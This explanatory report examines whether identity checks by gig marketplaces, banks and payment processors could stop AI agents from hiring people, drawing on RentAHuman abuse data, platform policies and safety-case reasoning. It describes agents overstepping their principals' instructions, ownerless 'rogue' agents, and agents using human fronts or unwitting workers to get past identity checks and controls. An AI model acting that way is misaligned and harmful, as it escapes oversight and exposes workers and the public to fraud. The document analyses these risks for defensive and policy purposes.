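# Identity checks on gig platforms and payment systems as a barrier to AI hiring people

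## How could an AI hire and pay a person?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as posting a job or sending a payment, with little human supervision. Agents work through software, so they cannot walk into a shop or carry a parcel, but they can use the websites where people sell that kind of work. Fiverr, Upwork and TaskRabbit run such sites for human customers. In February 2026, a site called RentAHuman opened that was intended for AI agents.

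Whether an AI agent can hire someone depends partly on the businesses that handle the hiring and payment. A marketplace, bank or cryptocurrency exchange may check that a customer is the real, named person or company they claim to be, and may turn away a customer who cannot prove it. These know-your-customer (KYC) checks exist mainly to hinder fraud and money laundering, but they might also make it harder for AI systems to hire people.

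The requester posts a task and pays for it, and the worker is the person who does it. An agent normally also has a principal, the person or company that it acts for and that is responsible for it. On RentAHuman, the principal is usually a company or a developer who connected the agent to the site, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

AI agents have already hired people. Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents by having them run small businesses, told its office agent to get a gym assembled. According to the company's own account, *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, the agent found a worker online, phoned him with instructions, watched him through a camera, paid him and left a good review. Another of its agents, Luna, runs a shop in San Francisco. Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and offered some applicants work after a single phone call of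 five to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. A third agent advertised for a café barista, screened the résumés, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offer, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. All of these accounts come from Andon Labs or interviews with it, and the company has an interest in the story, though it also publishes its agents' mistakes. In every case a company backed the agent. Luna spends from a corporate card provided by Andon Labs, which formally employs the shop's staff.

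### One errand, step by step

One errand JURIST found on RentAHuman is checking in person whether a shop address exists. Suppose an agent needs that done this afternoon.

To hire someone through a gig marketplace, an AI agent first needs an account there. Sign-up forms commonly require an email address and a phone number, so the agent also has to deal with an email provider and perhaps a phone company. An agent that has never used the site has no account and no way to pay, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls the "cold start" problem. Usually the agent's principal solves it. Krook (2026) notes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent needs its user's card details or login to hire through Fiverr or Upwork, and ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows that researchers likewise supplied the account in a 2023 test of GPT-4. The marketplace could ask for a name and proof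 of it before any work is done or money moves, but if the agent logs in with its principal's password, the name already on file is the principal's.

Next the agent posts the task, with a description, a place and a price. The marketplace receives this text and some technical trace of how it arrived. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 postings publicly visible on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026 and found that 99 had come in through channels meant for software and the rest through the ordinary web page. Some of the 99 may not have come from autonomous agents, because a person can post through a software channel or supervise an agent as it posts. Some of the rest may have come from agents, because a program that operates a web browser looks like a person. So a marketplace can often tell that software posted a job, but it has to ask who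 is paying. The text of the task rarely helps, because "confirm the opening hours" reads the same whatever the requester means to do with the answer.

Then the agent picks a worker by skill, location and price, and sends a message or telephones. The worker can ask who the job is for but has to trust the answer. On RentAHuman, the data field describing the requester was set to "human" on 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 that came through the software channels. The man who assembled the gym worked out that the caller was an AI because it "sounded like a bot", but he couldn't tell from that who would be paying him.

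Many marketplaces use escrow, meaning the requester pays in advance and the marketplace holds the money until the work is done. The money travels over a payment rail, which is any system that moves money, such as a card network, a bank transfer or a blockchain. *How to Count AIs* (2026) explains that when someone pays by card, the merchant learns that the card is valid, but the issuing bank does not reveal who the cardholder is unless legal process forces it to. As a result, the marketplace that arranges the work may know nothing about the cardholder except a valid card number, and the bank that could identify the cardholder knows little about the work.

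Cryptocurrency can remove the bank's half of the identity checks. At its launch, RentAHuman paid workers in stablecoins, cryptocurrency tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. If the requester keeps its tokens in a self-custodied wallet, an account that only the holder of a secret key can use, no company on the sending side can check the requester's identity. The marketplace still can if the payment passes through it. In the February sample, 290 of the 303 postings quoted prices in dollars or euros, and 13 quoted them in cryptocurrency.

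The worker sends a photograph of the shop front, and the agent approves it. At this point the marketplace still holds the money, so this is its last good chance to ask who is paying. Approval doesn't have to involve a person. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a group of postings that required workers to phone an organisation and send the result straight to a program, apparently with nobody reading it. Approval also doesn't reliably lead to payment. Of the 37 postings that requesters had marked as completed, 35 listed no hired worker, so the sample is much better evidence of what people and agents offered than of work they paid for.

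Finally, the worker cashes out by moving the earnings to a bank account or, if paid in tokens, by selling them through an exchange (an "off-ramp" that turns cryptocurrency back into ordinary money). The bank or exchange may well run a KYC check, but its customer is the worker, so the check identifies the person who photographed the shop rather than the requester. The bank or exchange could ask where the money came from, and an honest worker would name the marketplace or a requester known only by a username.

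### What a KYC check establishes

A know-your-customer (KYC) check links an account to the name of the person or company that the business had grounds to believe was its customer at the time. This helps investigators, who can later trace the account to someone who must answer questions.

An identity check does not show who operates the account later, or whether the operator is a person. Anyone who gives an agent their password gives it an account that has already passed the check. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists what a business does not know when an agent acts for a customer: who the customer is, whether the customer authorised this agent, how far the authority goes, and whether today's agent is the one the customer set up. A KYC check on the customer settles only the first. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore proposes a wider check that also covers who operates the agent, what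 it may spend, and who can pause it or undo what it did.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade and pay, observes that current KYC and anti-money-laundering frameworks assume human account holders. It is unclear who the "customer" is when an agent controls the account and transacts by itself. The survey proposes that whoever deploys the agent should pass the check at deployment, the company that runs the infrastructure should monitor transactions, and the agent should count as an automated process with no standing of its own. This works as long as there is a deployer who comes forward.

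### Five situations

What a check would have to catch depends on who, if anyone, stands behind the agent.

An AI agent may hire people because its principal asked it to, as Luna did for the shop. In that case, an identity check only has to establish that the principal is who they claim to be, which know-your-customer (KYC) checks do.

An agent may exceed its instructions while using its principal's accounts. In Krook's invented example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has hired people on Fiverr and built a pyramid scheme. Real cases are harder to establish. Mehta and Deshkumar found an account, apparently belonging to an AI coding assistant, that had posted seven software and design jobs, possibly without the developer's knowledge, but they could not rule out a person behind it. Identity checks are poorly suited to detecting that an agent has gone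 beyond what its principal authorised, because the name on the account is genuine and its owner would pass a repeat check.

An ownerless agent runs with no person or company directing it or answering for it. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI systems, calls agents that no human or organisation controls "rogue" and has examined how they might emerge and cause harm. No posting in the February sample is known to come from an ownerless agent. To detect one, an identity check would in practice have to catch a name that is invented or belongs to someone else. A KYC check is most useful in this one of the five situations, because an agent has no passport and no face to compare with a passport photo.

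That difficulty gives such an agent a reason to look for a human front, a person who lends, rents or sells their identity or account so that someone else can use it. A front who receives and passes on money for others is a money mule. In the fourth situation, the front knows that someone else is using their identity or account, whether or not they know that an AI is behind the request. The documents are real and the face matches them, so an identity check would have to detect that the person who passed it is not the one using the account, and the front has a motive to lie about that.

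The fifth situation is the same except that the front does not know they are one. They may think they are opening an account as part of an ordinary job. Criminal law has long used the term "innocent agent" for someone whom another person uses to commit a crime without their knowledge. Krook applies the term to workers hired by an AI agent, and points out that the agent could split a crime into errands that are each legal and look harmless. No document will show an identity checker that an honest customer is acting for somebody they have misunderstood, but asking the customer might, because an unwitting front has no reason to hide who asked them to open the account.

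One of these situations can lead to another. Some of the postings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected offered money for opening accounts, so an agent that hires someone in the way described above could get the account it needs for its next hire. An agent could also hire a person to act as its human front.

### Claims that a model cannot do something

Developers of advanced AI sometimes explain why they think a system is safe in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each step. One common type is the inability argument, which *Safety Cases* (2024) defines as the claim that AI systems are "incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting". To support it, testers think of ways the system could cause a catastrophe, design substitute tasks it would have to be able to do to cause one in those ways, and show that it fails these tasks even after extra training. *Towards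 evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reported that developers were relying primarily on inability arguments in late 2024, while *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that later safety cases would rest mainly on something else.

Testers often argue that a model can't carry out a harmful act by showing that it lacks some skill that, in the words of *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), "is assumed to be required" for it. Suppose the missing skill is a physical one, such as carrying out a laboratory procedure. The test result may be sound, but if the agent can pay someone who has the skill, the model no longer needs it, and the conclusion fails. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*, a report on RentAHuman, mentions that AI safety activists have often given this warning about systems without bodies.

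Identity checks might stop an AI from hiring someone, but a safety case that relies on them needs an argument from control, not inability. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* defines inability as what remains when the model is motivated to act and nothing else stands in its way, which excludes obstacles such as a marketplace's demand for a passport. An argument from control, the other main type, holds that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried. Those safeguards are normally the developer's own, but identity checks belong to marketplaces, banks and exchanges, which the developer neither runs nor can readily test. A safety case that already relies on control is less vulnerable to problems of this sort. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks an earlier safety case, finds many objections that would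 be fatal to an argument from inability alone but are less serious when the case relies mainly on control mechanisms.

A worker supplies hands and perhaps expertise, but the agent still has to know what to ask for, find someone willing, and judge whether they did the job properly. Luna picked a painter in Afghanistan for a shop front in San Francisco, and put 999 surplus toilet seat covers on sale after ordering 1,000 for the staff bathroom. These mistakes come from one shop and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they are weak evidence that later agents will be bad managers. A malicious user can already do physical work and hire people without help, so for misuse the agent mostly saves effort. The ability to hire matters most when no person is helping the model, as with an ownerless agent or one that has gone beyond its instructions.

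Testers could include hiring in the test by giving the model a budget and a working marketplace account and seeing whether it can get the missing step done. This would show what the model can achieve once it is past the identity checks. Testing the model alone can't show whether it could get past them, because that depends on the marketplaces and payment companies.

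## Whom do freelance marketplaces check?

Freelance marketplaces mostly check workers. Requesters can often start with contact details and a way to pay, although Upwork also asks some of them for a government ID and a selfie. An AI agent that hires people is a requester, so a strict check on workers doesn't stop it. That check may still help investigators find the worker, who might remember what the requester asked for.

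### Upwork, Fiverr and Taskrabbit

Upwork calls its requesters clients. It may ask them for a government ID, a selfie or a video meeting, a phone number, and confirmation of their location. It makes these checks at its discretion and doesn't tell clients what prompts them. Clients have seven days to respond to a notice, after which Upwork may put the account on hold. A client who doesn't verify may be unable to post jobs, message freelancers or work with them.

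Upwork tells freelancers about six occasions when it might check their identity, including when they join the site, apply for jobs open only to people in the United States, or return after a suspension, and when Upwork notices a possible mismatch. The name on the ID must match the name on the freelancer's withdrawal method and tax information. Freelancers who ignore a notice to verify their identity can't send proposals, accept direct offers or withdraw earnings.

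Upwork asks clients and workers for much the same proof of identity, but it has more leverage over workers because it holds their earnings. A client who wanted only one job done can abandon the account. An AI agent with no owner would probably fail the client check if Upwork asked it to verify its identity before the work was finished. The protection this gives depends on how many new clients Upwork asks to verify and how soon, and its help pages give neither figure.

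Upwork deletes its copy of the ID after 30 days, while the company that runs the checks keeps ID images for up to a year and selfies for up to three years. Investigators who ask in time could see who passed the check, but not who was using the account.

Fiverr asks more of sellers than of buyers. According to Fiverr's *Verify your identity*, opening an account requires no verification, but the company may later check "some of our customers". It gives people 14 days to respond, and those who miss the deadline lose the ability to sell, which has little effect on someone who only buys.

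New sellers may have to pass a phone check, declare their business status, and photograph a physical ID and their own face, according to Fiverr's *Verifying your identity as a new freelancer*. Software tests whether the ID and the selfie are authentic and then compares them. Fiverr keeps a seller's services out of its public catalogue until the seller completes the required steps.

Even so, Fiverr may not have a passport on file for every seller. Fiverr's *How to verify your personal and business information* describes a shorter process for people who say they sell outside their main job, in which they confirm a phone number and add a security question. Fiverr also warns buyers that it "cannot guarantee" sellers are who they claim to be, because the check relies on information the sellers provide.

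Taskrabbit, where people book help with errands and household jobs, has the clearest division between who is checked and who isn't. Everyone who registers as a worker must pass an identity check, according to Taskrabbit's *Identity Verification Process*. If the outside companies that run the check can't confirm someone's details, Taskrabbit may ask for a photograph of a government ID. Workers in the United States also pass a criminal background check of national, local and sex offender databases, according to Taskrabbit's *Overview of Trust and Safety*. Some workers face another identity check when their earnings reach a threshold set by the payment company Stripe, according to Taskrabbit's *Stripe Identity Verification*.

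Clients make promises instead. Taskrabbit's global terms of service (2024) require every user to register under their legal name with accurate details, such as an address, email or phone number. Users also promise that they are old enough to make a binding contract and have authority to act for any company they represent. An ownerless agent couldn't truthfully promise any of this, but the terms provide for background checks only on workers.

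Taskrabbit probably checks workers more closely because they enter clients' homes. Fiverr and Upwork have a similar reason to check sellers, who might take money and deliver nothing. A marketplace that wants to reassure paying customers has less reason to check their identities, since each extra step might drive some of them away.

### Mechanical Turk and marketplaces for agents

Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, might once have been an obvious place for software to hire people. Amazon closed it permanently on 30 September 2026, according to *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2026). The closure also removed Mechanical Turk's workers from two other Amazon services that let customers send data labelling or reviews to people.

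Before it closed, Mechanical Turk tied identity checks to payment accounts. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, told people signing up to link an Amazon Pay account, which Amazon could take up to 72 hours to verify. In *Unable to purchase prepaid HITs*, a question on an AWS forum, a user quotes help text saying that US requesters might need a verified payments account for purchases "above certain amounts". With such a threshold, Amazon would verify requesters who hire at scale but not small ones. The two sources differ on who needed verification, so Amazon may have changed its rules or applied them unevenly.

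According to RentAHuman's setup instructions, an agent can register its own account or use a pairing code that links it to a human operator. The agent also receives a cryptographic identity, an identifier derived from a digital key. This can show that two requests came from the holder of the same key, but not who the holder is.

Workers on RentAHuman can have verified profiles. The company's *Hire humans for any task* advises requesters to check a worker's verification before choosing, or to let their AI agent make the match. It gives workers no similar advice about requesters.

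Two smaller rivals, KlawWork and RentHuman, handle requesters differently. KlawWork offers workers three levels of verification, from an email address to a full ID check, and lets agents set the minimum level they will accept. The agents themselves need only an API key, a code that lets software use the service. RentHuman, which offers workers in Russia, approves each requester's API key manually, usually within a day. This doesn't prove the requester's identity, but it lets the company refuse a requester before the first task.

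| Marketplace | What it asks of workers | What it asks of requesters |
|---|---|---|
| Upwork | ID, selfie or video call, phone; location for some jobs | The same kinds of proof, but only after a notice |
| Fiverr | Phone and business status; ID and selfie from many new sellers | Nothing at sign-up; possible checks later |
| Taskrabbit | Identity check; criminal record check in the United States | Accurate contact details and a promise to use their legal name |
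| Amazon Mechanical Turk (closed September 2026) | Linked Amazon Pay account | Linked Amazon Pay account; perhaps more for large purchases |
| RentAHuman | Profile verification, which requesters can see | An account, which an agent can open itself |

Fiverr, Taskrabbit and RentAHuman mainly check workers. This is only partly true of Upwork, which asks workers and clients for nearly the same documents but at different times. Mechanical Turk's payment rules may have applied to both workers and clients.

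### Rules about software that hires

A marketplace could also forbid software from hiring. The large marketplaces have some related rules, but these mostly deal with spam, shared accounts or the quality of workers' output.

Fiverr's *Community Standards* bans the use of bots or other automated processes to send mass messages. An agent that writes to one freelancer about one job doesn't clearly break that rule. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* had a broader rule, which barred account holders from letting "any other person or entity" request or perform tasks through their accounts. It is debatable whether that covered an AI agent, because an agent may count as the account holder's tool rather than a separate entity.

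Taskrabbit's terms make clients fully responsible for the actions of their "Client Agents", the people they authorise to book a task or be present in their place. That clause was written about people, but Taskrabbit's password rule would cover software too. It makes account holders responsible for everything that happens under their password, even if they did not authorise it. If an AI agent exceeded its instructions, its principal would therefore have to answer for the booking. These rules do not stop the agent beforehand, and they do not help if the account belongs to an invented person.

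In July 2025 Upwork turned its AI assistant, Uma, into an agent that writes job posts, interviews candidates and reviews proposals for clients, according to Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global TOS* (2025). Upwork's research institute concluded that such agents still needed strong human oversight. Upwork's new terms that September made workers responsible for using generative AI honestly, for example by not passing off its output as their own work when the client has forbidden it.

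The same update strengthened Upwork's ban on sharing contact details or talking off the platform before a contract starts. That rule could help with agents as well as scams, because it keeps the negotiation where Upwork can see it.

By November 2026 Upwork had put its marketplace inside leading AI tools, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Embeds Freelance Marketplace Inside Top AI Tools* (2026). This might make requests through AI assistants normal, and Upwork could then no longer treat software as a warning sign in itself. An assistant that works through the client's own Upwork account also benefits from any check the client has passed. The client check would then become more important, because it would be one of the few ways to tell a company using an assistant from an AI agent acting on its own.

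### Whom the law identifies

Three laws require online marketplaces to collect identities, and all three focus on the party that sells.

Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online marketplaces to obtain identifying details from traders who offer goods or services to consumers. On Fiverr, for example, sellers declare whether the platform is part of their main job. Those who say yes count as traders and must provide personal or business information and an ID, and EU customers may see details such as their name and address. The law doesn't give sellers a similar way to find buyers.

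DAC7, an EU tax-reporting directive, requires platforms to collect details such as names, addresses and tax numbers from people who earn money through them, and to report those earnings to tax authorities. It covers personal services as well as goods, so a platform may have to identify someone paid to run an errand. The customer earns nothing from the errand and isn't reported as a seller.

The US INFORM Consumers Act requires online marketplaces to collect and verify bank, tax and contact details from high-volume sellers of consumer products. It covers goods, not labour, so it does not require marketplaces to identify freelancers or the people who hire them.

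Lawmakers wrote these rules to deal with sellers who cheat customers, sell stolen or fake goods, or hide income. A marketplace could comply with all three rules without knowing who any of its requesters are. They don't stop a marketplace from checking requesters voluntarily, as Upwork does. Upwork also cites a US government KYC programme as one reason for checking accounts, but it does so in its instructions to freelancers.

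### What requesters posted on RentAHuman

Mehta and Deshkumar's study of RentAHuman shows what requesters posted on a marketplace that required little of them. The two independent researchers separately judged whether each of the 303 postings in their February sample was relevant to security. They disagreed on 24, and when discussion didn't settle a disagreement, they treated the posting as harmless. Their agreement score was 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

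The 99 postings that arrived through software channels made up 32.7% of the sample and came from only 28 account identifiers. Mehta and Deshkumar looked for signs that programs had written them. About 42% of consecutive postings in these channels appeared less than a minute apart, compared with 17% of those made through the web page. The busiest account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, under three different names, including "Claude", the name of Anthropic's AI model.

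This is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't prove that any AI agent was acting on its own. A person can run a script that posts tasks quickly, and anyone can call an account "Claude". The site's labels aren't conclusive either, since nearly every requester was labeled "human".

The researchers sorted the suspicious postings into six classes:

| Type of task | Postings | Median offer per worker | Most workers sought in one posting |
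|---|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts for others | 8 | $13 | 100 |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | 1 |
| Gathering or checking information | 12 | $10 | 10 |
| Manipulating social media | 5 | $1 | 500 |
| Helping with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 | 1 |
| Abusing referral rewards | 5 | $4 | 50 |

In several of these tasks, requesters tried to buy an identity that would pass a check. One requester offered $12 to $15 for each new email account. Another offered $150 for a verified account on a financial platform, and 35 people applied. Five postings from software channels offered people $3 to $5 in cryptocurrency to register with a financial or cryptocurrency platform and pass its KYC check. These requesters probably wanted referral bonuses, so the workers may have kept the accounts, but the requesters still expected people to pass a KYC check for a few dollars.

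One posting sought a software engineer to take over someone else's professional profile and appear as that person in job interviews and daily team meetings. At $60 an hour for an estimated 30 hours, the work would have cost $1,800. A related posting attracted 72 applications. An AI agent would need a similar service from a person it hired as its human front.

These are asking prices, and the researchers don't show that anyone delivered an account at these prices. Their summary gives $25 per worker as the median price of the abuse, but that is the median for all the postings after they removed two joke postings priced at about $1 million. The medians for each class range from $1 to $60, and the figure for posing as someone else is an hourly rate.

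Some of the labels are broad. The 12 information-gathering tasks include a plainly worrying request to find and approach a named person in San Francisco, but also requests for a photograph of a glacier, delivery of a cold soft drink to someone in Barcelona, and seven calls about a public library. The researchers reasoned that the same methods could support surveillance or fraud. That may be true, but the count therefore includes tasks with no apparent victim.

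Abuse was common on marketplaces before agents arrived. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier studies finding that roughly 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, a site for human customers, involved abuse such as creating accounts. On RentAHuman, 35 suspicious postings would be about 12% of the sample. The studies used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but the RentAHuman data doesn't show that hiring by software attracts more abuse than hiring by people.

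About 92% of the postings allowed remote work. The researchers count 14 that required someone to be physically present, but the 8.3% share they report would be 25. Either way, most of these requesters wanted accounts, clicks, calls or skilled work done at a computer.

#### How well simple screening worked

Mehta and Deshkumar then tested seven simple rules for screening postings. The rules looked for requests to create accounts, shared login details, contact or payment outside the site, help with login codes, demands for confidentiality or impersonation, large numbers of cheap jobs, and campaigns to gain social media followers. Together they flagged 52 of the 303 postings, or 17.2%. The researchers judged 51 of these abusive and one harmless. The rule about large numbers of cheap jobs flagged 35 postings, including the harmless one.

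The result suggests that RentAHuman could have caught the crudest requests with little effort. It is weak evidence of how the rules would perform elsewhere, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the postings and tested them on the same 303. They also excluded obvious tests and spam when counting mistakes. They acknowledge that a more careful requester could avoid the rules by presenting the task differently.

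The counts don't match either. The six classes add up to 35 postings, but the screening test counts 51 cases of abuse. The researchers mention adding two borderline cases and placing two postings in more than one class, but that can't explain a gap of 16. They also report that the rules caught every posting they had labelled suspicious, yet it is hard to see which rule would catch a call about a library's opening hours. The safest conclusion is that about 12% to 17% of the postings looked suspicious to the researchers.

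The sample covers only about the first two weeks of the site. More than half of the postings date from launch week, when journalists and curious developers were probably trying it out. After that week, the share of postings from software channels fell to 24.3%. The researchers couldn't read private messages between requesters and workers. To see how payment worked, one of them completed a small social media task and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. A single attempt can't show how often workers go unpaid.

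The proposed remedies include limits on how fast an account can post, human approval of risky tasks, accurate labels for AI requesters, and protection for workers who have already done the job. They don't include making requesters prove their identity. Some of these measures might slow down even an agent with a valid identity behind it, whereas an identity check would not.

### Where RentAHuman stands now

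RentAHuman is still open, and its own figures suggest most of its growth came early. It reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of launching. By July 2026 it claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST, and by December its home page listed more than 787,000 profiles.

The number of profiles is a poor measure of hiring. On the day of the study, the site advertised 12,049 "total bounties" but had 303 public postings. Mehta and Deshkumar found that those postings offered exactly 12,049 places for workers, so the site was probably counting places. There were about 45 registered workers for every place. Founder Alexander Liteplo claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks, or four cents a month per user, in *RentAHuman*, a listing by the start-up investor Y Combinator.

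RentAHuman now advertises storefront inspections, parcel collection, sign campaigns, product testing and data collection. It still offers software channels for agents and holds payments in escrow. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) says the site pays people once the job is complete, although the researcher who tried it in February received nothing.

The abuse figures are for the site as it was in February, and RentAHuman may have improved its screening since then. It has at least added spending controls, according to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* (2026), a July profile of its software interface. The profile lists card payments through Stripe and the stablecoin USDC as the two ways to fund escrow.

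## What must banks and payment processors know about a payer?

A bank must know who its own customers are. A payment processor, a company that moves money between buyers and sellers, usually has to identify the businesses and people it pays. Neither has to identify a payer who is another company's customer, so a marketplace may know nothing about a cardholder except that the card works.

In the United States these duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act, a law against money laundering, and from regulations issued by FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office.

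### What a bank must ask

A US bank must obtain a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before it opens an account. For a US person, the identification number is a taxpayer number. Anyone else can give a passport number, or the number of another government document that shows nationality or residence and has a photograph or similar safeguard. The full rule is *Customer identification program requirements for banks* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

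The bank must then check these details well enough to "form a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. It may look at an unexpired passport or driving licence, compare the customer's answers with a credit agency's records or a public database, contact the customer, or ask another financial institution for a reference. The rule allows people to open accounts without visiting a branch, and it doesn't require the bank to compare a face with a photograph, though a bank may decide to.

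The bank must collect the four details before it opens an account, but it can verify them within a "reasonable time" afterward. It sets its own terms for what the customer may do in the meantime. Its procedures should also cover when it will close the account of a customer whose identity it can't verify and when it will report that customer to the government. For credit cards, the bank may instead get the details from a third party, but it must do so before it extends credit.

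A bank must keep a customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes, while Upwork deletes its copy of an ID after 30 days. An investigator who wants to know who paid for a job a few years ago will therefore probably learn more from the payer's bank than from the marketplace.

When someone opens an account for another person, the bank must identify the person represented, because that person is the customer, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual for US bank examiners. The manual is about human representatives, but the same reasoning suits an AI agent with a principal, since the bank would identify the principal, not the software. If the agent has no owner, the bank would have nobody to identify, because no legal system recognises the AI that does the hiring as a person, as JURIST points out.

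### Money transmitters and the processor exemption

US regulations treat most non-bank companies that move money as money transmitters, a category that covers anyone "engaged in the transfer of funds" unless an exemption applies.

Money transmitters have lighter duties than banks. The Federal Register (2011), the US government's journal of rules, lists the duties of money services businesses, a group that includes money transmitters. These businesses must have a written programme against money laundering, report large cash transactions and suspicious activity, and keep records of certain transfers. Most must also register with FinCEN. The law firm Venable's *Payments Law Tool Kit* adds that money transmitters must collect required information on customers, train staff and hire an independent auditor every year. Neither source lists a duty to collect the same four details from every customer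 at the start, as banks must.

Some payment processors don't count as money transmitters. The regulation, which QuickCEN reproduces, exempts a company that only helps people pay for goods or services "through a clearance and settlement system by agreement with the creditor or seller". Banks use clearance and settlement systems to pay each other. A FinCEN administrative ruling sets out four conditions for the exemption, all of which a processor must meet. Venable explains that the system must admit only institutions that the Bank Secrecy Act regulates.

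FinCEN applies this to outgoing as well as incoming payments. FinCEN (2014) ruled on a company that collected payments for merchants, non-profits and religious organisations through card operators and the ACH network, which carries ordinary US bank transfers. FinCEN warned that the company couldn't claim the exemption if it paid its clients outside such a system. A marketplace that paid workers in stablecoins might have the same problem, because anyone can use a blockchain.

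The exemption requires the processor to have an agreement with the seller. In a gig job that is the worker, or perhaps a marketplace acting for the worker, so the processor doesn't need an agreement with the requester. If a marketplace counted as a money transmitter, it would have to collect information on its customers, probably including requesters. The exemption may therefore remove one of the few federal duties that could make a marketplace find out who is hiring.

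Whether a particular marketplace qualifies depends on the facts, and states have their own money transmission laws. Vermont, for example, exempts a company that collects payment for goods or services on the payee's behalf under a written agreement, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Here too, the agreement is with the payee.

### Whom Stripe identifies

Stripe processes card payments for RentAHuman. Its terms allow only business use of its main services and forbid customers from renting out or transferring their rights to use them (Stripe, 2025). Only the business and its authorised representatives may use its account, and the business must make sure of this. Stripe may rely on any instruction that comes from inside the account. So if a company lets an AI agent into its Stripe account, Stripe can treat what the agent does there as the company's own decision.

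Workers get a closer check than payers. In many countries, a platform that passes money to other people has to verify who they are, according to Stripe's *Marketplace payment processing APIs*, and needs details such as legal names, dates of birth, tax numbers and business registrations. Stripe has a reason to stress how heavy this duty is, because it sells Connect, which does the checks for platforms, but the practice is common. For example, Handshake's *How to Set Up Stripe* tells workers on the Handshake AI platform that Stripe will verify their identity before they get paid.

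Requesters who pay by card don't go through any of this. They need a working card, but they have no account with Stripe and don't accept its services agreement.

A marketplace has a financial reason to care whether a payer's card is stolen. In the set-up that Stripe's *Build a marketplace* describes, Stripe registers workers, while the platform handles disputed charges and refunds. That encourages marketplaces to look for signs of card fraud, but they have no reason to look further if the cardholder accepts the charge, even if an AI agent is using the card.

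Checks on payees could still hinder an ownerless agent indirectly, because it needs money before it can hire anyone. If it tried to earn some by selling work on a marketplace, the processor would ask it for a legal name and a tax number. If it already had a working card, it might be able to hire people there without giving either.

### Following $118

If an agent offers $100 on RentAHuman for a photograph of a shop front, the requester pays $118, because RentAHuman adds an 18% fee, according to the French technology site Clubic. Once the requester or its agent approves the photograph, the worker can withdraw the $100 through Stripe Connect.

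The table shows who has identified whom at each step. API Evangelist lists only cards and the stablecoin USDC as ways to fund escrow on RentAHuman, so the bank transfer column describes a similar marketplace that accepts transfers.

| Stage | Card payment | Bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The requester has an account | The card issuer has identified the cardholder | The requester's bank has identified the account holder |
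| The $118 leaves the requester's account | Stripe has identified RentAHuman, but has only card details for the requester | The marketplace's bank has identified the marketplace, and usually receives the sender's name |
| The marketplace holds the money | RentAHuman knows the requester's username and contact details | The marketplace can compare the sender's name with the requester's profile |
| The $100 goes to the worker | Stripe has identified the worker | The marketplace's processor has identified the worker |
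| The worker receives it | The worker's bank has identified the worker | The worker's bank has identified the worker |

With a card payment, at least two companies have identified the worker by name, but only the card issuer has identified the cardholder. The issuer's only record of the errand is a $118 charge from RentAHuman.

An investigator could still trace a payment from the worker back to the cardholder by asking RentAHuman for the payment record, Stripe for the name of the bank that issued the card, and that bank for the cardholder's name. Each step might require a court order or subpoena, and a foreign issuer would make it slower. This is a reasonable way to solve a serious crime after it has happened, but it is far too slow to stop an errand that takes an afternoon.

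A bank transfer makes the payer easier to identify, because the marketplace usually learns a name that a bank has already checked. The marketplace could refuse the job if that name didn't match the requester's profile, but it still wouldn't know who had ordered the transfer.

US law lets a bank rely on another institution's identity check if that institution is federally regulated, has its own anti-money-laundering programme, and signs a contract to certify every year that it is doing the checks. Gig marketplaces aren't normally part of this arrangement, so what a card issuer knows about the cardholder stays with the issuer unless the payment comes with something extra, such as a signed credential that names the agent's principal.

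### When the agent uses its principal's card

An agent that pays with its principal's card passes as the principal. Clubic reports that under RentAHuman's terms, the client is responsible for what the agent does and must pay the people it hires.

If the agent has gone beyond its instructions, spending limits and human approval before it spends are more useful than another identity check.

A requester on RentAHuman can set alerts, a spending cap and automatic top-ups, according to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman Wallet API*. The software accepts amounts up to $100,000, and a requester can also remove a limit. At $118 a task, a $500 cap would allow four errands like the photograph, and a $100,000 cap would allow 847. Much of the protection therefore depends on the figure the principal picks and on keeping the agent away from the settings, because programs can change the cap through the same interface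 that reports the spending. Automatic top-ups work against a cap, because without them the agent would have to stop and ask for money when the balance ran out.

Approval by a person is stricter. OpenTrain, a hiring platform that agents can use, requires a person to confirm when an agent wants to hire someone or fund their work, even if the account already holds enough credit. If an agent repeats a request, OpenTrain returns the approval that is already waiting instead of creating another. If the agent asks again to hire the same person on different terms, the new request replaces the old one. OpenTrain says it requires confirmation because a bug, a misread requirement or a prompt injection (text that tricks an agent into following a stranger's instructions) could be expensive.

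Requiring the user's approval would have caught the pyramid scheme in Krook's invented example, because the user would have seen each hire before it happened. Approval works less well when every errand looks innocent, and a busy user may start confirming requests without reading them. A spending cap limits the total without anyone having to review requests, but it lets through anything cheap.

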